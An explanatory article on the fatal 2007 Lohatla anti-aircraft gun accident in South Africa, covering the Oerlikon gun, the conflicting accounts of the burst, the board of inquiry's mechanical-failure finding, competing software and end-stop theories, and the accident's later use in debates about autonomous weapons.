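# The 2007 Lohatla anti-aircraft gun accident

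## What happened at Lohatla on 12 October 2007?

On 12 October 2007, during an exercise at the South African army's Combat Training Centre at Lohatla in the Northern Cape, a twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft gun swung away from its target and fired along the line of guns beside it. The burst killed nine soldiers and, by the official count, injured fifteen. Early press reports described a suspected computer fault, but the military's board of inquiry later blamed a broken mechanical part. The accident has since become an example in arguments about autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once activated.

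### The gun

The weapon was an Oerlikon GDF Mk V, or GDF-005. It belongs to a family of towed guns that the Swiss firm Oerlikon Contraves developed in the late 1950s. According to *Oerlikon GDF*, a technical reference page, buyers in more than 30 countries have bought over 2,000 of them. The gun has two 35 mm cannon side by side on a turntable, which is mounted on a four-wheeled carriage pulled by a truck. It can rotate a full circle at up to 112 degrees a second, and is effective against aircraft and ground targets out to about four kilometres.

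To hit an aircraft, a gunner must aim at where it will be when the shell arrives, which is hard to judge by eye. The guns therefore usually work with a separate fire control unit. According to Army Recognition, a defence news site, a Skyguard radar unit typically tracks aircraft up to 20 kilometres away, computes the firing data and controls two guns at once. The crew can also operate a gun locally. The gunner then steers it with a joystick and aims through a sight, and on older versions two loaders feed in the ammunition.

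The Mk V dates from 1985 and has its own power supply, automatic loading and a computerised sight that works out range and aiming point for the gunner. The Canadian army, which used the type until 2005, normally ran its guns in pairs under a Skyguard radar, but each could operate independently, according to the RCA Museum's *35MM Oerlikon Skyguard SWE*. In theory, automatic loading cuts the crew from three to one, but at Lohatla each gun had a crew of four.

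The Mk V carried a computer, as the first newspaper reports stressed, but how much the computer did depended on which of two firing modes the crew used. The defence minister, Lekota (2007), explained the modes to parliament after the accident in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*. In manual mode, the crew sights the gun on a target and then clamps the barrels in position. In electric mode, the crew leaves the barrels unclamped, and they move within safety boundaries that a computer has set in advance. All the guns at Lohatla were in manual mode that day.

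The South African army reportedly bought 169 guns of this family in 1963, together with 75 fire control units of an older type, and had 48 of the guns upgraded to Mk V in 1990, according to Engineering News' *SA air defence artillery to be upgraded by German group*. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reported for the Sapa news agency that the 48 entered service in 1991. If those dates are right, the gun that killed the nine soldiers had a mount more than forty years old and fittings from around 1990.

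### The morning of the exercise

Mosiuoa Lekota's statement to the National Assembly is the fullest public account of the sequence of events, and it exists in two versions. The text on the government's website is dated 12 October 2007, but Lekota gave the speech on 16 October, and the text mentions events after the 12th. The official transcript of the National Assembly (2007) records the speech as delivered. The two versions differ mainly on how long the burst lasted.

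The soldiers came from 10 Air Defence Artillery Regiment in Kimberley. They arrived at Lohatla on 10 September for Exercise Seboka, an annual exercise of about 5,000 soldiers, and began with dry firing (drill without ammunition). On 10 October the regiment's 102 Battery went through the same shoot that 101 Battery would attempt two days later. All eight guns worked, and each fired between 500 and 800 rounds. Both versions of the statement date this shoot to 10 October, but *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), a Sapa report of the speech in the Mail & Guardian, dates it to the day before the accident. 101 Battery spent 11 October preparing.

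101 Battery began its own shoot at seven in the morning on 12 October, using live ammunition for the first time. The safety officer was a Captain Mpele, whom Lekota called experienced. Eight guns stood in a line facing north, 20 metres apart "for instructional purposes", so the line was 140 metres long. The targets were on the ground, 1,500 to 2,000 metres away. Lekota mentioned no radar or fire control unit directing the guns. By his description, this was simple shooting with clamped barrels rather than the air defence work Oerlikon had built the gun for.

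As the guns opened fire, the one at the far right (eastern) end of the line had a stoppage, an interruption in firing such as a jam. Technicians repaired it while the other seven guns kept firing. Lekota told parliament that stoppages happen from time to time and that repairing one gun while the rest continue is normal drill. When the repaired gun started firing again, it "swung completely to the left" and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots. The shells hit the neighbouring gun first. Lekota said the same burst killed or injured soldiers at all the guns further along.

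The gun had to turn about 90 degrees to point down the line. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008), an article in the technology publication ITWeb, gives the same angle. At the mount's top powered speed, that turn takes about 0.8 seconds. Nobody has published how fast the gun actually turned, but at anything near that speed the crews to its left would have had no time to take cover.

The statement did not explain how the gun could move this way when, in manual mode, the clamp is there to prevent it. In the National Assembly (2007) debate of 18 October, when the parties replied to the minister, the opposition member M R Sayedali-Shah asked why the clamps had not been in place, who should have seen to it, and whether the technician had declared the gun safe to fire again after the repair. J H van der Merwe, of another opposition party, said that some of the crew were apparently volunteers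 with only a few months' training, and doubted that they belonged in a live-fire exercise yet. Lekota had asked for patience until the inquiries finished, and the debate produced no answers.

The time of the accident is uncertain. Press reports, starting with the Mail & Guardian's *Nine soldiers killed in shooting accident* (2007), put it at about nine o'clock. But Lekota said that the acting commander of the air defence artillery left a planning meeting to go to Lohatla at eight, immediately after the accident. The discrepancy doesn't affect the cause, but it shows that even basic facts reached the public imprecisely.

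### The dead and the injured

All nine of the dead belonged to 10 Air Defence Artillery Regiment. The Department of Defence's *Defence on accident during operation Seboka* (2007), a statement of 14 October, gives their names, ranks and ages:

- Staff Sergeant John Bezuidenhoudt, 30
- Bombardier Khangeziwe Malaza, 24
- Gunner Emmah Mthimunye, 20
- Gunner Rhulani Mtileni, 23
- Gunner Sebenzile Nhlabathi, 20
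- Gunner Thapelo Nkwana, 21
- Gunner Sammuel Nyembe, 22
- Gunner Botse Seipato, 21
- Gunner Rudzani Siphuma, 21

Malaza, Mthimunye, Mtileni and Nhlabathi were women; the other five were men. Some early reports mentioned a tenth death, which the army denied at the weekend and Lekota denied again in parliament. *Lekota on tragedy* (Misbach, 2007), a newspaper report on his speech published the day after it, still reported ten deaths.

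Counts of the injured ranged from 11 to 15 in the first days. The army counted 14 on 14 October: seven in hospital in Bloemfontein and seven with slight injuries at the training centre's sickbay. Lekota's list two days later has 15 names, with the same seven in hospital but eight people with lighter injuries at the training centre. It includes K M Pitso, the gunner on the gun that fired, whom doctors were treating for trauma.

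Lekota told parliament that the shells had come from everyone's right, so the survivors had lost right hands or right legs. His own list mostly supports this. Of the seven people whose wounds it describes, five were hurt in the right arm or leg, two of them so badly that surgeons amputated the right forearm. The other two were wounded in the lower left leg and the shoulder blade. For crews facing north, this pattern is consistent with a gun firing from the eastern end of the line.

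### Conflicting accounts of the burst

The first detailed newspaper story, *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), appeared the morning after the accident and gave a quite different account from the one Lekota later gave parliament. In this version, a shell went off by accident while soldiers were clearing the jam, setting off other ammunition in the magazines. The gun then swung through 360 degrees "like a high-pressure hose", spraying hundreds of shells around a position of five guns until it emptied two 250-round magazines. The reporters presented parts of this as what "is believed" to have happened, and the army spokesman they quoted was also still relying on assumptions.

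The accounts compare as follows.

| Account | Guns in the line | Rounds per magazine | Shells fired | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosken and colleagues, 13 October 2007 | 5 | 250 | Hundreds, until both magazines were empty | 11 |
| Lekota, published statement | 8 | 137 | 15 to 20 from one barrel in under a second | 15 |
| National Assembly, transcript of the speech, 16 October 2007 | 8 | 137 | 15 to 20 from one barrel in one-eighth of a second | 15 |
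| Mail & Guardian, agency report of the speech | 8 | Not given | 15 to 20 from one barrel in one-eighth of a second | 15 |
| Engelbrecht, 25 January 2008 | Not given | Not given | 8 in two seconds | 15 |

On 18 October 2007 the blog lemonodor (2007) compared the minister's account of a short burst with a technology site's story of a berserk "robot cannon" and asked, in effect, how both could describe the same event. The gun's rate of fire helps to assess the two accounts. Each barrel fires 550 rounds a minute, according to *Oerlikon GDF*, and the manufacturer, Rheinmetall, gives the same figure for the current version in *Oerlikon Twin Gun GDF009 TREO*. That is about nine rounds a second from one barrel, or eighteen from both.

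At that rate, one barrel takes between 1.6 and 2.2 seconds to fire 15 to 20 rounds, and fires about one round in an eighth of a second. The figure Lekota gave in his speech is therefore impossible. The official transcript has the same words, so the agency did not mishear him. The published version is closer, but also impossible, because one barrel can fire at most nine rounds in under a second. Both barrels together could fire 15 rounds in that time, but Lekota was clear that only one had fired.

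The source of the eighth-of-a-second figure is unknown. It may be the flight time of a shell. At the muzzle velocity of 1,175 metres a second that Rheinmetall lists for standard ammunition, a shell covers the 140 metres from the first gun to the last in 0.12 seconds, almost an eighth of a second. Someone may have calculated this for the minister, and the figure may then have been mistakenly applied to something else. The match may equally be a coincidence.

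Engelbrecht's eight shots are too few for two seconds of continuous fire. One barrel fires eight rounds in about nine-tenths of a second and would fire eighteen in two seconds. The two seconds may have included the time the gun took to swing round, but Engelbrecht did not say where the numbers came from. Lekota's 15 to 20 shots would fit Engelbrecht's two seconds, and Engelbrecht's eight shots would fit Lekota's "under a second". The gun could have fired either burst, and no public document establishes which is right. The firing probably lasted between one second and a little over two.

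The rate of fire alone does not rule out the story of the hundreds of shells, because two barrels could fire 500 rounds in about 27 seconds, but the Mk V does not carry that many. Two magazines of 137 rounds, Lekota's figure, make 274, and *Oerlikon GDF* gives a total of 280 for the versions with automatic loading. A data table on the same page, covering the older GDF-003, lists 124 rounds ready to fire and 126 in reserve on the carriage, 250 in all, so the reporters may have applied a whole gun's figure to each magazine. Emptying the Mk V's actual magazines would still have taken about 15 seconds of continuous fire from both barrels, and neither Lekota nor Engelbrecht described anything like that.

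The wounds do little to show whether the gun at the right-hand end fired one short burst to the left or spun round repeatedly, because its shells would have reached the crews from their right either way. They do count against a gun spraying shells from the middle of the position. According to press accounts, the shells were explosive, and the Mail & Guardian's *Investigation into military accident under way* (2007) reports that two of the soldiers whom Lekota visited in hospital had shrapnel wounds. So few shots could therefore hurt so many people, because one shell could injure several people standing near a gun.

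The early version still appears in the South African War Graves Project's online entry for one of the dead, *In Memory Of Nyembe, Sammuel Sphiwe*, which describes hundreds of shells, five guns and 250-round magazines.

Hosken and colleagues were also the source of the best-known human detail of the accident. They wrote that a female artillery officer went forward to help the gunner clear the jam, and that when the gun went out of control she tried to shut it down but could not, because "the computer gremlin had taken over". They did not name her or know whether she had survived. Sapa repeated the story the same day. On 18 October two members of parliament praised the officer's courage. One of them, S N Swart, used the newspaper's phrase "desperate bid", which suggests that the tribute rested on the press report and not on separate knowledge.

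Lekota did not mention her in either version of his statement. He said technicians dealt with the stoppage, and the only casualty he identified as a commissioned officer was a Captain Ndlovu, a man. The woman may still have existed, since an unhurt officer would not be on a casualty list, and somebody may well have run towards the gun. But a burst of one or two seconds is too short for anyone to reach the controls, try to stop the gun and fail, so the rescue attempt cannot have happened as the newspaper described.

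## What did the official investigations find?

Four bodies investigated the accident. The police worked with forensic experts, the SANDF convened a board of inquiry, and the air defence artillery began an investigation to supplement the board's, as Lekota told parliament. The Labour Department also investigated, according to the Sowetan. Only the police and the board are known to have reached conclusions, and only an outline of those conclusions is public.

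The board had the widest task, which was to establish the cause, decide whether anyone was criminally or civilly liable, and recommend ways to prevent another accident, the Mail & Guardian reported when the board began work. Johan Jooste, a retired major general, led it, and Lekota described him as not "beholden" to anybody. A technical committee examined the gun, led by engineers and scientists whom Semono called independent. But the SANDF was still investigating itself under one of its own former generals. The press reports do not name the committee's members, so outsiders cannot judge how independent those members were.

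### The findings of January 2008

On 25 January 2008 Lekota told reporters in Pretoria that a mechanical failure had caused the deaths. The board found that the connection between the "hand-motor actuator selector lever" and the traverse gearbox had broken on gun number 124, which fired down the line. The traverse gearbox is part of the gearing that turns the gun sideways. Ten of the army's 48 Mk V guns had sheared pins, cut through by a sideways force.

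The technical committee also learned that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country. Lekota said the manufacturer had never told South Africa about this failure, how to correct it, or what maintenance the part needed. He did not know whether the foreign failure had killed anyone.

The police and the board both blamed a mechanical error and ruled out human negligence and a software fault, according to Engelbrecht. A police spokeswoman, Captain Cherelle Ehlers, had already said that a preliminary investigation showed no sign of negligence, and SANDU said that the police ballistics report pointed to a mechanical malfunction. The police answered to a different minister, so their agreement gives the board's finding some support, but it is unclear whether they did their own engineering work or relied on the army's technical committee.

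These findings are known only from reporters' imprecise accounts of a press conference. Semono wrote "selector level" for "selector lever" and called the foreign weapon a "MK-35", apparently confusing the gun's version with its calibre. Engelbrecht called it only "a similar weapon". It is therefore unclear whether the pin that failed abroad was in a Mk V or another gun of the same family.

### How a broken connection could free the gun

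Neither reporter explained what the selector lever does, or why its failure would let a gun swing through 90 degrees. The names of the parts allow a reconstruction. A powered mount usually has two drives: a motor for fast movement and a hand drive for fine adjustment or for when the power is off. A "hand-motor" selector lever presumably switches the gearbox from one to the other. If so, the failure may have gone like this:

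1. A spring pin, a small metal pin that holds mechanical parts together, sheared in the lever's linkage. This is an inference, though a fairly safe one. The board found sheared pins on ten guns, and Army Technology, a defence trade site, traces the accident to broken spring pins. Neither report of the press conference actually says that a pin sheared on gun 124.
2. The connection between the lever and the gearbox broke. This is the board's finding, and the only step that the published findings state.
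3. The lever no longer controlled the gearbox. It could have pointed to "hand" while the gearbox had slipped out of gear, leaving the turntable free to turn, or while the gearbox was still connected to the motor. This is inference.
4. Some force turned the gun to the left. This too is inference, and there are two obvious candidates.

One possible cause of the gun's turn is recoil. The two cannon sit on either side of the turntable's centre. When both fire, their recoils roughly balance, but a cannon firing alone pushes its own side of the turntable backwards, so the left-hand cannon would turn the gun left. Only one barrel fired the fatal burst, though Lekota did not say which. If recoil turned the gun, the burst must have begun while the gun still pointed north. Its first shells would then have gone towards the targets or across the empty ground in between, and only the later ones down the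 line of guns.

The other possible cause is the motor, which could have turned the gun before it fired. This fits slightly better with Lekota's account, in which the gun swung before the burst. But he was summarising for parliament and may not have meant to give a strict order of events.

Neither explanation accounts for why the clamp did not stop the gun from moving sideways, as it should have in manual mode. The published findings do not mention the clamp. If it held the turntable directly, a fault in the gearbox should not have released the gun, so either the clamp itself must have failed or the crew had not fastened it after the repair. Alternatively, the clamp may have worked through the gearbox and been disabled by the same break.

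They do not mention the repair either, although the gun swung immediately after technicians had worked on it. Technicians may need to move a gun by hand to reach a jam, which could have meant using the selector lever. The repair may have broken a weakened pin, or moved the lever after the pin had already broken. It may also have had nothing to do with the accident. The full report presumably covers the repair, since the stoppage was the only known difference between gun 124 and the seven others that morning.

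### Ten guns out of 48

Ten guns in 48 is about 21 per cent, so the defect in gun 124 was probably not isolated. The same part was breaking across the fleet, and the army either did not know or did not understand the danger. It is unclear from Semono's report whether the ten included gun 124, or whether the board inspected all 48 guns. If it did not, the true number could be higher.

The army had stopped firing all its 35 mm anti-aircraft guns until it knew the cause, according to a government answer from late 2007 published by People's Assembly, a website that covers South Africa's parliament. Most of the sheared pins had therefore probably broken before the accident, and crews had been firing guns with broken pins. If the ten guns were scattered at random through the fleet of 48, any group of eight would have about an 87 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

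None of the eight guns in 102 Battery's earlier shoot had swung out of position. The Mail & Guardian's account of Lekota's speech suggests that these may have been the same eight guns. If so, gun 124 had already fired at least 500 rounds without trouble.

So a sheared pin probably could not send a gun swinging without some other condition, such as a particular lever position, one barrel firing alone or a clamp left open. The board's finding identifies the part that broke but does not explain why the break was fatal on gun 124 and apparently harmless on the others.

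### Negligence and the manufacturer

The finding that nobody was negligent is hard to reconcile with a broken part in a fifth of the guns. They had been in service for about 17 years, and somebody was responsible for maintaining them. The army's best defence is the allegation that the manufacturer never told South Africa that the pin could fail, or how to check it. If that is true, technicians who followed the manual would have had no reason to inspect the pin.

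That defence depends on whether the manufacturer knew about the earlier failure, but Lekota did not say when the pin abroad had failed or whether the army that owned the gun had reported it. Even if the manufacturer knew and kept quiet, an owner that inspects its guns thoroughly might find sheared pins without a warning. SANDU took this view, and its acting national secretary, Pikkie Greeff, said that the police finding vindicated the union's earlier concern about the age and maintenance of the guns, and implied that the Department of Defence was legally liable.

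Lekota would not name the manufacturer, but the gun bears the name of its maker, Oerlikon. Engineering News notes that Oerlikon was a predecessor of the German arms group Rheinmetall. Lekota said that he still had to brief the cabinet before deciding on any action, and that he did not know whether the company had accepted responsibility. No public reply from Oerlikon or Rheinmetall has come to light, nor has any sign that South Africa took the company to court, so the allegation remains untested.

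An inquest could have tested it, because inquest hearings in South Africa are public and consider whether anyone is to blame for a death. The engineers would have had to explain the failure there. In January 2008 the Northern Cape police handed their file to the local director of public prosecutions, who, Engelbrecht wrote, would probably order an inquest. There is no public record of one, or of the Labour Department's conclusions.

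Compensation is almost as poorly documented. By late 2007 each bereaved family had received 6,000 rand for the funeral and other costs, and the families of the injured 3,000 rand for travel to Bloemfontein, according to the answer that People's Assembly published. The money did not come from public funds. The army also flew the bereaved to Kimberley and Lohatla for the memorial service and for rituals at the site, and helped them claim insurance. Major General Roy Anderson, the chief of the defence reserves, had set up a fund for public donations. Lekota promised retraining for some of the injured, in some cases with further education at the department's expense.

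These were payments for immediate needs. As the investigations ended, SANDU was demanding "proper offers of compensation" for the injured and the families of the dead. It is not publicly known whether the department made such offers or whether any family sued.

### What became of the guns

The army had withdrawn the Mk V guns from service by the time Lekota announced the findings. The board recommended inspecting and maintaining the guns before the army trained with them again, and training without live ammunition. It also recommended redesigning the guns to make them safer to handle, then running operational tests to decide whether the army should accept them again. SANDU had asked for a stricter measure, the withdrawal of all similar weapons until independent ballistic experts had certified them safe.

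The call for a redesign implies that the gun depended too heavily on the pin, which is a more basic fault than the phrase "mechanical error" suggests. Maintenance can deal with a pin that has only worn out. Army Technology later called the cause a "design flaw", a term that does not appear in the press reports of the board's findings.

The army withdrew the guns only until the inquiry ended, although Semono wrote that it had "decommissioned" them. An undated Army Technology article reported that the army had ordered $446,898 worth of spares and accessories for the guns. The order followed an earlier contract with Intertechnic Contracting to support the 35 mm guns and a smaller 23 mm type. Engineering News' *European major suggests local content for possible SA air defence upgrade* reported that the army's mounts were still Mk V in September 2013 and discussed upgrading them to the newer Mk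 VII standard.

Rheinmetall won that work in March 2014. The contract covered new Skyshield fire control units and upgrade kits that would let some of the guns fire the company's Ahead ammunition, which releases a cloud of tungsten pellets in front of the target. Shephard Media's *Rheinmetall signs South African air defence contract* lists the same two items. Neither report mentions any change to the traverse gearbox, the selector lever or the pins. The army may have dealt with those separately in the years between, but there is no public evidence that anyone carried out the redesign the board had asked for.

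In 2008, Lekota said that the manufacturer had failed to warn South Africa of a dangerous fault. Six years later, the army gave the manufacturer's successor the contract to modernise the same guns, which also suggests that the government did not hold the accusation against the company for long.

### The unpublished report

Lekota had promised parliament that the SANDF would publish "the results of the investigation" as soon as possible, and the next day he promised a "vigorous and transparent" inquiry. The board had finished its report by mid-January 2008, and officials discussed it with the families on 12 January. Five days later Lekota's spokesman, Sam Mkhwanazi, said that the ministry was unlikely to release the whole report, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008). He could not yet say whether even the findings would become public.

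SANDU wanted the findings published "without further delay" so that people could compare them with those of the police and the Labour Department. Pieter Groenewald, the defence spokesman of the Freedom Front Plus, a small opposition party, wanted the whole report published. He argued that parliament could not oversee the army without it, and that readers needed to see how the board reached its conclusions and whether its deductions were correct.

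His other argument, that there must have been negligence if the families could bring a civil action, was weaker. They might have had a claim against the manufacturer even if nobody in the army had been careless.

Eight days later, Lekota announced some results at a press conference. This arguably met the wording of his promise to publish results, but it did not meet Groenewald's demand. Lekota gave the board's conclusions without the evidence for them, so anyone who doubted the mechanical explanation had nothing to check it against.

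Groenewald raised the matter again under Lindiwe Sisulu, a later defence minister. According to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report*, Sisulu told parliament that the report was complete and that, because the incident was sensitive, the chief of the SANDF would brief her on the findings in person if she asked. This implies that she had not yet been briefed, at least a year after her predecessor had announced the findings to the press. She also said that 21 members of the force had died in training and exercises since 2005, a total that would include the nine killed at Lohatla.

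Groenewald answered that she should publish the report immediately. He also asked why a broken pin had been enough to cause the accident when the gun had separate "static safety pins" to limit where it could fire. This question is part of the wider argument over missing end-stops.

The article on Sisulu's reply is undated, but she was defence minister from May 2009 to June 2012, so the reply came within that period. Groenewald also complained that the SANDF had not finished its inquiries into the deaths of three parachute soldiers. The South African Government's *Fatal parachute accident at 44 parachute regiment* (2009) records the deaths of two paratroopers on 5 November 2009, and its *Fatal parachute accident* (2011) announces another death on 21 February 2011. If these are the three he meant, the reply came between February 2011 and June 2012, but he did not name them and may have been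 referring to an earlier death.

No copy of the board's report has surfaced in public since then, nor any announcement that the SANDF has released it.

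## Could software or missing safety stops have been to blame?

The broken connection between the selector lever and the traverse gearbox can explain how gun 124 was able to turn, but it does not by itself explain what made the gun fire while turning, or why nothing stopped it before it pointed at the other crews. Engineers, analysts and politicians offered several other explanations in 2007 and 2008, but most address only one or two of these three questions.

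### Richard Young's case for a software fault

The fullest argument for a software fault came from Richard Young, an electronics engineer and the chief executive of C2I2, a South African defence company. In an ITWeb article of 16 October 2007, four days after the accident, he said he could not believe that the cause was purely mechanical. His company had worked on two programmes to upgrade the air defence artillery in the mid-1990s, Projects Catchy and Dart. He said he had seen a gun "go out of control several times" during trials at Alkantpan, a firing range of the state arms agency Armscor. The testers put up steel poles on each side of the gun, with a rope between them, to keep it from swinging, but the gun eventually knocked the poles down.

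The rest of his case was less direct. He said someone had told him at the time that Oerlikon had warned it had not designed the Mk V for fully automatic control. South Africa automated the guns anyway, and did so without Oerlikon's help because it was under an arms embargo. Armscor also allocated money one year at a time, which often meant rushed programmes, and Young suspected "major shortcuts" in the tests meant to show that the upgraded guns were fit for service. He wanted the board to examine the software for the fire control system and the gun drives (the motors that move the gun), and to find out which company had written it.

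Few other commentators had Young's inside knowledge of the upgrade programmes. He also had an interest in the outcome, because an inquiry into the upgrades would have examined either his own company's work or other contractors'. ITWeb did not report what C2I2 had supplied.

His strongest evidence is what he saw at Alkantpan, but it is not clear evidence of a software fault. A gun with a broken connection in its traverse gearing might have swung about similarly, and the board later found sheared pins in ten guns. Oerlikon's warning is second-hand and vague. In *Software kills soldiers*, a discussion on the South African forum MyBroadband, an anonymous commenter pointed out that the warning might only have meant that Oerlikon had left automatic control out of this version, or hoped to sell the army another one.

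The dates are also hard to reconcile. Engineering News dates the conversion of the 48 guns to Mk V to 1990, several years before the programmes Young described. The United Nations lifted its arms embargo in May 1994, so his remark about the embargo fits the 1990 conversion at least as well as work in the mid-1990s. Engelbrecht (2007), in *A million rand a shot*, wrote that the guns' controls had "only recently become software-enabled", which suggests an even later change. It is therefore unclear what software gun 124 carried, or whether the guns Young saw at Alkantpan had the same equipment.

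Young's account also complicates Lekota's complaint that the manufacturer had not warned South Africa about the pin. If the army had modified its guns during an embargo without Oerlikon's involvement, the company may not have been sending the army maintenance notices. But a pin had also failed on a similar gun abroad, so the weak part was probably Oerlikon's and not a South African addition.

Helmoed-Römer Heitman, an analyst for the military publisher Jane's, told the Weekend Argus, in a remark that ITWeb repeated, that if a computer error had caused the accident, investigators might never find the reason. They can find a sheared pin afterwards, but a faulty command to a motor may leave no trace unless the system keeps a record, and nobody has said whether the Mk V kept one. This makes software hard to rule out, but it isn't evidence that the software failed, and Heitman did not claim that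 it had.

### An explosion in the magazines

Jim O'Halloran of the reference work *Jane's Land-Based Air Defence* thought a "simple mechanical failure" more likely than a software fault. Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* reports the explanation he gave New Scientist. The propellant of a shell jammed in the breech could have gone off and ignited the ammunition in the magazines, and the explosion could have sent the mount spinning.

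O'Halloran and the board both gave mechanical explanations. His began with a jammed round and exploding ammunition, while the board blamed a break in the gearing that turns the gun. The board's finding therefore supports his doubts about software but not his account of what happened.

He seems to have been explaining the early press version of the accident. MountainRunner's *Automation not a factor in ‘Robotic rampage’?* quotes a New Scientist passage that closely follows the story by Hosken and colleagues, including the details of the female soldier and the nearly full magazines.

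The explosion theory does not fit well with Lekota's later account. He told parliament that technicians had already repaired the stoppage by the time the gun swung, and he did not mention an explosion. Cartridges that explode in a magazine scatter fragments around the gun rather than sending a burst of shells down one barrel. They would also have endangered the gun's own crew first.

### What manual mode rules out

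The guns were in manual mode and, according to Lekota's statement to parliament, had no radar or fire control unit that could have sent them a false target. A targeting error is therefore unlikely. An error in electric mode's computerised boundaries should not have mattered either, because the gun was not using them.

But manual mode does not rule out every electrical fault. The Mk V has its own power supply, and Lekota did not say whether selecting manual mode cut the power to the motors. If it did not, a bad switch or a stray signal could have started the traverse motor. He also did not say whether anyone had checked the setting on gun 124 after the repair. Technicians might have switched modes to move the gun while they worked on it, but there is no evidence that they did.

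The sheared pins are the best evidence for the board's explanation. They show a recurring weakness in the fleet, apparently in the mechanism the board blamed, and nobody has produced comparable evidence of a software fault. But the public findings do not explain what sheared the pins. Wear or poor design could have done it. A motor pushing against a clamped gun might also have done it, in which case an electrical fault might have occurred before the pin broke.

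The board presumably considered this, since Engelbrecht reported that it had ruled out a software fault. It is less certain how widely its engineers searched. In *Accident investigation*, a conference poster from South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, Kirsten (2008) says the technical committee's task was to investigate "the failure identified by the failure review board". This suggests that another body had identified the failure before the committee began. The committee may then have concentrated on how that part broke and spent less time on other possible causes, but this inference rests on one sentence in an abstract.

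### What made the gun fire

The simplest explanation is that the crew was already firing the gun. Lekota said that it swung "when the gunners continued firing" after the repair. If the gunner was pressing the trigger when the mount came loose, the gun could have kept firing without any fault in the firing mechanism. At the gun's rate of fire, a gunner who took a second or two to realise what was happening and let go would have fired roughly the number of shells that Lekota and Engelbrecht reported.

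The short burst supports this explanation. The gun fired at most 20 rounds, a small part of a full magazine. A stuck firing mechanism, or a computer that kept ordering the gun to fire, would probably have caused a longer burst, unless the gun jammed again or had little ammunition loaded. However, no public document states that the gunner was holding the trigger, and the explanation is weaker if the gun finished its swing before the burst began. In that case, the gunner might have pressed the trigger accidentally as the mount jerked round, or a second fault might have fired the gun.

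The main explanations compare as follows.

| Explanation | What let the gun turn? | What made it fire? | Why did nothing stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken lever connection (board of inquiry) | The break disabled control of the traverse gearbox | Not explained; the crew may already have been firing | Not explained |
| Software or electrical fault (Young, October 2007) | The motor moved the gun without an order, despite the clamp | A false command, or the crew | No independent safeguard cut in |
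| Exploding ammunition (O'Halloran) | The force of the explosion | The jammed round went off | Not explained |
| Clamp left open after the repair | Nothing held the gun against recoil or the motor | The crew was already firing | The clamp was the only restraint that Lekota mentioned |

The explanations in the first and last rows could both be true. A broken connection could have freed the gearbox while an open clamp left the gun free to swing. The opposition therefore had good reason to ask about the clamps.

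### The argument over end-stops

An end-stop is a physical device that prevents a gun from turning beyond its permitted arc of fire. In October 2007, Young had asked whether the guns had such arcs and whether electromechanical end-stops enforced them. By January 2008, after the board had ruled out software, the end-stops had become his main argument. He told Engelbrecht that his information suggested they were not in place. If they had been, he said, they would have stopped the gun from swinging out of its arc and disconnected the mount's electrical and hydraulic systems. In his view, fitting them was a standard safety procedure, and he was sure there had been negligence.

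This argument is stronger than his earlier one because it does not depend on why the gun turned. A solid stop blocks a gun whether a motor, recoil or a software error is moving it. Cutting the power would also stop a motor, and might stop the gun from firing if the trigger used the same supply.

The gun had to turn so far to hit even the nearest crew that a stop at Lohatla would not have needed to be precise. If a stop had held the gun to 30 degrees left of north, its shells would have passed about 35 metres in front of that crew, and farther in front of the others. The stop would still have needed to be strong, as the fallen poles at Alkantpan showed.

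Young's factual claim is the weak point, because he did not say where his information came from and no public document records whether gun 124 had end-stops that day or whether army rules required them. An anti-aircraft gun needs to turn through a full circle in combat, so any stops would presumably have been removable, and crews would have fitted them for training.

In some later retellings on the internet, gun 124 switches itself to automatic mode and breaks through safety poles and tethers. Neither Lekota nor the reports of the board's findings mentioned a change of mode or any poles. The poles probably come from Young's description of the Alkantpan trials.

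Politicsweb reported that Groenewald pressed Sisulu to publish the board's report and pointed to the gun's "static safety pins", an argument similar to Young's. He may have meant the same devices as Young, or a different kind of lock. If the guns had such pins, either nobody had inserted them on gun 124, which would raise the question of who had left them out, or they had failed too, which would mean that the board's public explanation had omitted an important failure.

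### Two causes and a finding of no negligence

The board could have been right about the part and Young right about the stops, because a broken part and a missing safeguard can both cause the same accident. The gun would not have swung if the connection had held, and a stop that held would have made the swing harmless. Engineers add safeguards because parts break, and Young made this point in October when he said that such a system should always fail to a safe state.

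Other arrangements at Lohatla also made a single failure more likely to be deadly. The guns stood in a straight line, so one gun pointing sideways endangered all the crews beyond it. The repaired gun went straight back to live firing with those crews still in place. Lekota said it was normal drill to repair one gun while the others fired, but that does not show the practice was safe. For instance, the crews could have moved away while the repaired gun fired a few test rounds.

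This makes the finding of no negligence hard to accept without the full report. In South African law, negligence depends on whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm and taken steps to prevent it. If the manufacturer kept quiet about the pin, the army may have had no reason to foresee that particular failure. But even without knowing about the pin, the army could have foreseen that a gun might swing, because the clamp was meant to prevent that. If Young was right about Alkantpan, people working on the army's upgrades had seen it happen in the 1990s.

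The finding has a reasonable defence. If the clamp alone satisfied the army's rules, the soldiers and technicians at Lohatla could have followed every rule without using end-stops. The fault would then lie with whoever wrote the rules or accepted the gun into service, and the board may have considered only the people present that day. Engelbrecht's short report of the finding does not make clear whose conduct the board examined.

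The government never publicly answered the question about end-stops. According to the reply published by People's Assembly while the board was still working, the SANDF could review its measures only after the findings were released. The closest thing to an answer is the board's call for a redesign, which Semono reported in January 2008. But the reports of the board's recommendations do not mention end-stops, safety pins or the clamp, so it is unclear whether the redesign was meant to include a barrier to stop a loose gun from swinging towards neighbouring guns.

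## How did the accident become an example in debates about autonomous weapons?

Technology blogs spread news of the accident outside South Africa within a week. By the time the board of inquiry's findings came out in January 2008, people abroad had been telling it as a story about a robot for three months. Academics were still relying on press reports from 2007 as late as 2025.

### How the gun became a robot

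South African reporters had written about a computerised gun and a "computer gremlin", but American technology writers described the gun as a robot. Noah Shachtman, who wrote for Wired magazine's Danger Room blog, seems to have had the most influence, since several of the others credited Wired. Boing Boing (2007), a popular group blog, quoted his post on 19 October. He wrote that advanced weapons are "essentially robotic" and that once in a while they "start firing mysteriously on their own". He was more careful about Lohatla itself, reporting only that the SANDF was looking into a possible software glitch.

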